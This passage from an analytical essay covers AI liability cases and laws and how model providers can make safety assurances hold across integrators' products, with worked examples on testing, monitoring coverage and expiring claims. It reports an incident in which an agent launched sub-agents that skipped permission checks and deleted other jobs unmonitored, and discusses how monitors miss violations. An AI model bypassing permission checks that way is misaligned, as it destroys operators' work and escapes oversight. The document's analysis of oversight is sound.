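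On 21 May 2025 the court allowed the claim against Google to continue. It held that using technology similar to what Google had already made public would not make Google a component supplier. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and supplied cloud computing that the product could not have existed without. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company's work designing car seats with a carmaker did not count as substantial participation.

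At this stage the court had to treat Garcia's allegations as true, so it decided only that she could try to prove them. Google disputed them. A spokesperson told Law360 that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

The case never reached a decision on Google's liability. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits by families (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked*). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that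 the terms were not immediately available.

The ruling is therefore a weak guide to what an ordinary API provider owes. Google's relationship with the app was unusually close. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that Google also licensed the company's technology and hired back key engineers. A provider that sells the hobbyist access through a website has no such ties. The case also wasn't about misuse, since the boy used the app much as its makers intended, by talking to its characters.

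A model provider that sends engineers to a robot company, studies its design and adjusts the model to suit the arm would learn a great deal about what its model can reach, but it would also come closer to substantial participation. This gives the provider an awkward incentive to ask no questions, since it would then be safer from this type of claim. The car-seat case suggests that some collaboration is harmless, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against it.

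The court also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted the app's maker. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, not just a careless failure to notice it. It also requires substantial assistance, which means more than generic, routine business services. Garcia could point to internal Google research on the dangers of its models and to services tailored to one customer. Here too, a provider that knows little about its customers is less likely to be held liable.

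### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). In the robot case, neither the model provider nor the hobbyist could use the defense that the model decided on its own to swing the arm.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains the concern behind the bill, which is that courts may struggle to apply rules that depend on foreseeability and blame when autonomous systems behave in ways their developers and deployers did not foresee. Without the law, a company might have argued that the more unpredictable its system was, the less responsible it should be.

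The law's effect is probably modest. A letter to the governor published by the University of San Diego (2025) supported the bill as clarifying what even its opponents agreed the law should be. An analysis for the California Legislature found that companies facing AI lawsuits had relied on other defences, such as free speech or the failure to prove negligence, and that the bill only removed another possible defence.

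AB 316 prevents companies from blaming the machine, but CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) notes that a defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A defendant can also argue that somebody else was partly at fault, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *California AB 316*. The model provider could therefore tell a Californian court that the accident happened because the hobbyist ignored its terms and fitted no force limit.

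### Does liability restore the assurance or only pay when it fails?

Liability can make an assurance more reliable by giving the provider a financial reason to prevent accidents. Suppose 10,000 hobbyists connect one provider's model to strong home robots, and each robot has a 1 in 5,000 chance of seriously injuring somebody in a given year. That would mean two injuries a year on average. If the provider had to pay €200,000 in compensation for each injury, it would owe €400,000 a year. A safety check that prevented three quarters of the injuries would save it €300,000, so a check that cost €200,000 would be worth buying.

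If only half the victims won compensation, the same check would save the provider €150,000. A provider that cared only about money wouldn't buy it, although it would prevent as many injuries as before. Many victims might not win, because some wouldn't know that a model was involved, some couldn't prove a defect, and others would have suffered a kind of loss that the law doesn't cover. The directive gives the model provider no incentive to prevent the wholesaler's forged invoice.

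Lawsuits can also produce information. A court can order a company to disclose what it knew, and the directive requires EU countries to publish final judgments from their appeal courts, which the Commission will collect in a public database. Companies can settle before a court rules, though, as Google and Character.AI did. The family may prefer a settlement because it brings compensation sooner and spares them a trial, but other providers and integrators then learn little about what went wrong.

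A provider that can be liable for a defective component has a reason to ask, before any accident, what its customers are building. But if knowledge or involvement could later count against it, it also has a reason not to ask. Judging providers by what a reasonable provider should have known would weaken that second incentive, as would giving them credit for checking. Under the American rules in Garcia's case, aiding and abetting required actual knowledge, while the EU directive judges defects by more objective tests. The EU's approach seems better to me on this point.

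Even a well-designed liability rule can't establish whether a particular assurance is true. A provider might pay the neighbour in full and still have had no idea how many other robots its model could move. Compensation also works only up to the amount a company can pay. A large provider can easily afford to pay for a broken wrist, but a company that would be bankrupted by a harm costing €10 billion has no further financial reason to prevent one costing €100 billion.

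## Can a provider give an assurance that holds across other people's products?

A model provider can't inspect every product that its customers build, but it can change what it claims about them. It can test the model with the access that integrators might add, so that the claim no longer depends on what they connect. It can limit the claim to deployments that meet certain conditions, and enforce those conditions. Or it can put an expiry date on the claim and reassess it when customers go beyond what the provider tested. Each approach has drawbacks, and a provider whose model can pay bills probably needs to combine them.

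### Testing with the access that integrators might add

Suppose the provider simulates a wholesaler and its bank, gives the model a payment tool that needs no approval, and sends it 500 forged invoices. If the model pays none of them, the provider has much less need to know which customers have a payment tool, because its assurance now rests on what the model does with the access.

A model that never fails in 500 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.6% (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence). If customers received 100,000 forged invoices a year, a model with that failure rate would pay about 600 of them.

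The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks for tests of a similar kind. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups named on its safety and security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk. Appendix 3.2 requires the companies that sign the Code to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, for example by changing its tools and scaffolding or by training it further. At a minimum, signatories must:

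- match the ability of the relevant misusers to get the most out of the model
- match the expected context of use, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access.

Integrations that are "planned or considered for the model" inform the expected context. Integrations currently used with similar models also inform it if the signatory knows of them and "cannot exclude a similar use" of its own model.

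Similar models can include a competitor's. If a competitor's model already pays bills inside a popular bookkeeping product, a signatory that knows about the product should give its own model a payment tool when it tests a systemic risk to which payments are relevant. A ban on such use in the signatory's terms is arguably not enough if customers routinely ignore it, because the text uses the word "exclude" and not "prohibit".

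The condition that the signatory must know of an integration could give signatories a reason not to look for integrations, as some liability rules do. Other parts of the Code make ignorance harder to claim by requiring signatories to gather information about each risk and monitor their models after release. They also suggest doing market analyses and watching software repositories and public forums. A signatory that did this would probably notice a payment server with thousands of downloads, but not a private tool a software firm wrote for one client.

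The expected context is also narrower than the widest access an integrator could plausibly give. Under one of the Code's recitals, signatories should consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the other software into which the model may be integrated. But the minimum in Appendix 3.2 covers only integrations that somebody has planned, considered or already built, so it could exclude the first person to connect a model to a new kind of machine.

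Thorough tests are slow and can be dangerous. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. A realistic test also needs realistic access, which can lead to break-ins if the isolation fails, as happened during Irregular's tests.

### Safety buffers

Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require model providers to include "buffers" that allow for likely modifications. These buffers are much like the margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues ask for. A provider that wanted to permit riskier modifications would need a larger buffer and would have to specify the point at which a customer has probably exceeded it.

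The published version of the article gives some idea of how large a buffer might have to be. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on techniques that improve a model after its main training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the cost of the original training.

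If these figures apply to a dangerous task, a model that only just fails it has almost no safety margin. A provider could ask whether a model trained with 20 times the computing power would still fail. But the provider may not have such a model to test, and integrators can combine several techniques. The figures come from 2023 research on general benchmarks, so they are only a rough guide to fraud.

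Buffers protect against improvements in what a model can do, but not against a new connection that lets it use an ability it already has. For example, if a model can already fill in a bank transfer correctly, a buffer offers no protection when an integrator connects it to a payment tool.

### Parts that pass their tests separately

A product can fail even if every part has passed a test. Neumann and Singh argue that most evaluations examine either the model or the finished application. Tests of the model leave out the other components, while tests of the application may reveal a bad result without showing which components produced it. They propose that auditors also study the "cascade", meaning how components and the companies that control them affect one another.

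The invoice assistant could fail in this way. The provider has trained the model to ask when an account number looks unfamiliar, but the software firm has instructed it not to bother the clerk with minor questions. A separate program shortens each invoice before the model reads it, and drops the notice that the supplier has changed banks. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but together they make a forged invoice more likely to get through.

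Neumann and Singh support their argument with a short survey of the literature and their imaginary mental health chatbot. They ran no experiment, so the paper doesn't show how often cascades cause harm or how many of them a better audit would find. They do cite evidence that performance degrades when small models work in sequence. Among other things, they call for methods that follow data through the points where components interact.

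A provider can't test every combination of tools. With 20 tools there are more than a million possible sets (2²⁰), even if the instructions stay the same. Giving the model all 20 at once may not be the worst case, because one of them might be a supplier register that helps it recognise a forged invoice. A good test of wide access therefore also includes dangerous combinations without the helpful tools.

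### Limiting the claim to deployments that meet conditions

If the model fails when it has a payment tool and no approval step, the provider can limit its claim to customers who keep that step. Anthropic already treats two products differently in this way. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is on general release with broader blocking classifiers, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Because the weights are the same, any difference between the safety claims for the two must come from the conditions of use.

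Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of duty that regulators could place on model providers. Most of their examples concern fine-tuning, so the table shows how the same duties would apply to a payment tool.

| Option | Applied to a payment tool | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Check whether the model pays forged invoices | The provider can't predict every design |
| Monitoring | Look for payment tools in the traffic, and cut off or report customers who break the rules | The provider needs to read, and perhaps store, customers' data |
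| Restrictions on modifications | Reject requests that offer the model a payment tool | Careful customers lose the tool too |
| Customer vetting | Check a firm's record before it may add the tool | The provider needs to know about breaches at other companies |
| Buffers | Require fewer errors in tests than would be acceptable in use | Nobody knows how many fewer |
| Licences and agreements | State the payment limits within which the claim holds | Customers may ignore them |
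| Information sharing | Tell the software firm how often the model missed a forgery | The firm has to act on it |

Williams and colleagues favour placing duties on providers first, partly because many providers already carry out some of them. They also want policymakers to watch whether modified models cause harm, since some integrators may eventually need duties of their own. These integrators would register with an authority and show either that their changes don't raise the risk to an unacceptable level, for instance because they leave the provider's safety case materially intact, or that they have dealt with the added risk. A software firm could do this only if the safety case stated which kinds of access it covered.

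Vetting a company doesn't stop other people from obtaining its access. According to rud.is, in April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a platform to get an API key for several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview. They could reach that model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Another of Anthropic's conditions failed for much longer. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside firms that supply human feedback used its models without the classifiers that should have blocked dangerous biological requests. Only those firms had vetted the workers. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. A provider that relies on a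 safeguard therefore needs some independent evidence that the safeguard is working.

A provider would have more direct control if it hosted the tools itself. It could offer a payment tool that runs on its own servers and sends nothing to the bank until a named person has approved the transfer. The wholesaler's finance manager couldn't switch off the approval step. But the provider would have to hold access tokens for thousands of company bank accounts, which would attract thieves, and customers could still connect their own payment tools.

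An attestation is a customer's statement that it meets a condition. A signed form is easy to provide, but the finance manager could sign it without checking the settings. A recorded test in which the assistant tries to make an unapproved payment is better evidence. It would be better still if the bank confirmed that the assistant's account can prepare payments but not release them, because the bank enforces that limit and the software firm can't remove it.

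### How many violations would monitoring miss?

An invented provider has 20,000 customers. (Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service had more than 18,000 by late 2023, according to Williams and colleagues.) 3,000 of them give the model a tool for paying bills, on condition that a person approves every payment, but 400 have dropped the approval. The provider can read the traffic of 65% of those 400, or 260 customers, and its monitor detects half of these, or 130. The other 270, which are 1.35% of all customers, continue to let the model pay bills without approval.

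If *V* is the number of violators, *c* the share of them whose traffic the provider can read, and *d* the share of those that it detects, then:

remaining violators = *V* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

Even with perfect detection (*d* = 1), 140 violators remain, or 0.7% of all customers. Improving the monitor cannot reduce that number, because their traffic never reaches it.

| Share of violators with readable traffic | Monitor detects half | Monitor detects 90% | Monitor detects all |
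|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 270 remain | 166 remain | 140 remain |
| 90% | 220 remain | 76 remain | 40 remain |
| 100% | 200 remain | 40 remain | 0 remain |

This provider should probably improve its monitor first, because raising detection from 50% to 90% would leave 166 violators, while raising coverage from 65% to 90% would leave 220. The floor matters more as the monitor improves.

The calculation assumes that violators are as likely as other customers to have readable traffic. If violators preferred zero data retention, and the provider could read the traffic of only 40% of them, the floor would rise to 240.

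It also assumes that every customer the provider finds restores the approval step and keeps it, and that no other customer drops it. If the provider searched only once and 20 more customers dropped the step each month, the 270 would become 390 after six months.

Finally, counting customers gives them all equal weight, even if their stakes differ. Suppose each violator with unreadable traffic pays out ten times as much as each of the others, perhaps because banks and hospitals restrict what traffic the provider may keep. Perfect detection in the readable traffic would then remove 65% of the violators but leave 84% of the money at risk.

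False alarms are another drawback of monitoring. Among the customers whose traffic the provider can read, about 1,690 have a payment tool and follow the rule. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would flag about 85 compliant customers along with 130 violators.

The provider could reach some of the remaining violators by asking all 3,000 customers with payment tools for a recorded test, which doesn't require the provider to read their traffic. If half of the 140 restored the approval step to pass, the floor would fall to 70.

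### Getting more coverage

In 2026 Anthropic tried to increase its coverage by keeping data from customers of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including customers with zero data retention. It promised to delete the data afterwards, except in rare cases, and to record every access in a log that its reviewers couldn't alter. According to rud.is, Anthropic had seen criminals use stolen accounts and API keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests.

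Businesses resisted the policy. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes an alternative, similar to OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, in which the monitoring data stays in the customer's own cloud account and the customer decides who reviews flagged activity. Leaving the review to the customer works well if a thief has stolen the wholesaler's key, but less well if the wholesaler's own finance manager is breaking the rule.

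Coverage can be low even inside a provider's own company. In figures rud.is takes from the August report, Anthropic monitors all of one category of internal agent traffic, but only 0.2% of a remaining category of API traffic that shows signs of tool use. Random sampling at that rate would have a 0.2% chance of including a single wrong payment, but about a 63% chance of including at least one of 500. It can therefore find a customer who never approves payments, but it will usually miss a single disastrous payment.

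Anthropic has had an incident of this type on its own computers. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks. One of them deleted many other computing jobs. No monitor covered these agents, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

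### Giving the claim an expiry date

Suppose 2,400 of the invented provider's customers pass a recorded test of their approval step, and 5% of them change their payment set-up each month. After six months, about 640 would have a set-up that nobody had tested. If the tests expired after three months instead of six, the number would reach only about 340 before customers retested, but they would have to test twice as often.

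The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains much of what an expiry rule needs. Before release, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report justifying its view that the systemic risks are acceptable. The report must explain the signatory's uncertainties and assumptions about how others would integrate the model, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

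A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include new tools for the model, a material change in its integrations, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. For its most capable models, the signatory must also send an update at least every six months unless, for example, the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed.

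The weakness is again that updates depend on what the signatory knows. The deadline for an update runs from when the signatory "becomes aware" of the grounds for it. The Code also requires a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, but only if the signatory has that information. If the wholesaler's bank adds a payment tool and nobody tells the signatory, the report stays the same.

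A provider can reduce this problem by choosing triggers it can observe. It could reopen the claim when the number of customers offering a payment tool doubles, when a public payment server passes a certain number of downloads, or when another company reports a loss. Without such triggers, a fixed six-month review may be too slow, because the number of public tools would grow about fivefold by the next review if it kept growing at the average rate in Stein's count.

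Reports can also be out of date when they appear. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July, about a month before publication.

The same report shows that Anthropic retroactively raised its rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low", after it discovered the missing biological classifiers, according to rud.is. Readers of the previous report had relied for months on a rating that did not account for the gap.

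A review is less useful if the wording of the claim changes at the same time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant people to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give such people significant help but says the models don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but a reader comparing two reports needs the result under both versions.

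An outside reviewer could insist on that. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the risk reports, but it didn't request one for the August report. thezvi thinks the Trust should at least do so next time.

### What developers' frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assesses how likely severe harm is "in the context of deployment", using threat models that take OpenAI's safeguards into account. This is the right thing to assess for an assurance about access. For a bookkeeping product, however, that context includes the software firm's code, the bank's permissions and the clerk, as well as OpenAI's safeguards.

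eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework and tightening network access and permissions across its own research systems. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with Californian law and with the EU's Code, which calls for testing with known integrations.

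In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looks at sabotage within an organisation. Anthropic used the model heavily, and certain customers had access through a limited release. Claims about deployments are much easier to check for a small group like this than for thousands of integrators. For its models in general, Anthropic says it updates its usage policy and detection methods according to how people use the models. This helps keep the rules current, but a customer can't tell from an updated policy whether an earlier safety claim still holds.

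### Would worst-case tests block useful products?

If providers had to withhold every model that fails when given the widest access, they might have very little left to sell, because almost any model that can pay a real invoice will sometimes pay a forged one. Williams and colleagues warn that providers with a strong incentive to prevent harmful modifications might prohibit all modifications, at the expense of useful products. They call this a "misuse-use trade-off".

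Instead of banning a tool after a failed test, the provider can use the result to decide which kinds of access need conditions. A model that pays forged invoices can still be allowed to read invoices and prepare transfers for a clerk to approve. In the invented example, banning payment tools would take them away from the 400 customers who dropped the approval step, but also from the 2,600 who kept it. Asking all 3,000 for a recorded test would be far less disruptive. The provider could also let the model pay small bills without approval if the bank enforced a low daily limit.

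A ban makes more sense when a single failure could kill many people. The provider might then accept the loss of 2,600 harmless products to prevent a few dangerous ones, particularly if it can't tell the two kinds apart.

Competition makes restrictions less effective, because a customer who loses a tool with one provider can connect another provider's model to the same bank account. rud.is complains that Mythos 5 remains restricted while GLM 5.3, which the blogger considers equally capable, is freely available. Whether or not the two are equal, this argues against some restrictions but not against testing. Whichever provider it chose, the wholesaler would want to know how often the model pays forged invoices.

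### Rewriting a weak assurance

The table shows a weak assurance that the invented provider might give, and a sounder version of each line.

| Weak version | Sounder version |
|---|---|
| "Our model can't lose your money." | "When we gave this version of the model a payment tool with no approval step, it paid 40 of 500 forged invoices." |
| "It has no access to payment systems." | "Our own apps don't give it a payment tool. Of our 20,000 API customers, 3,000 have told us that they do, and others may not have told us." |
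| "Our terms require a person to approve every payment." | "At 2,400 of those 3,000 customers, a recorded test shows the bank refusing an unapproved payment. We make no claim about any other customer." |
| "We monitor for violations." | "We can read the traffic of 65% of our customers. In that traffic, our monitor found half of the violations that we planted to test it." |
| "The model is therefore safe for bookkeeping." | "On the day of the test, the model could not send money from the tested account without a person's approval. That person may still approve a forged invoice." |
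| No end date | "This statement expires on 30 June. We will withdraw it earlier if we replace the model, or if a customer that passed the test reports an unapproved payment." |

The first line no longer includes the claim that the model can't do harm, because the test showed that it can. The fifth line is in the past tense and names the tested account, because the assistant might still reach the company's money through another account or a browser logged in to the bank.

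The longer, sounder version would be harder to sell. A competitor could quote the 40 forged invoices in its own advertising, even if it had never run such a test, so each provider has a reason to keep its results private unless the others publish theirs too. But the wholesaler can act on the longer version. It can ask whether it is one of the 2,400 customers and, if it isn't, ask its bank to refuse unapproved payments.
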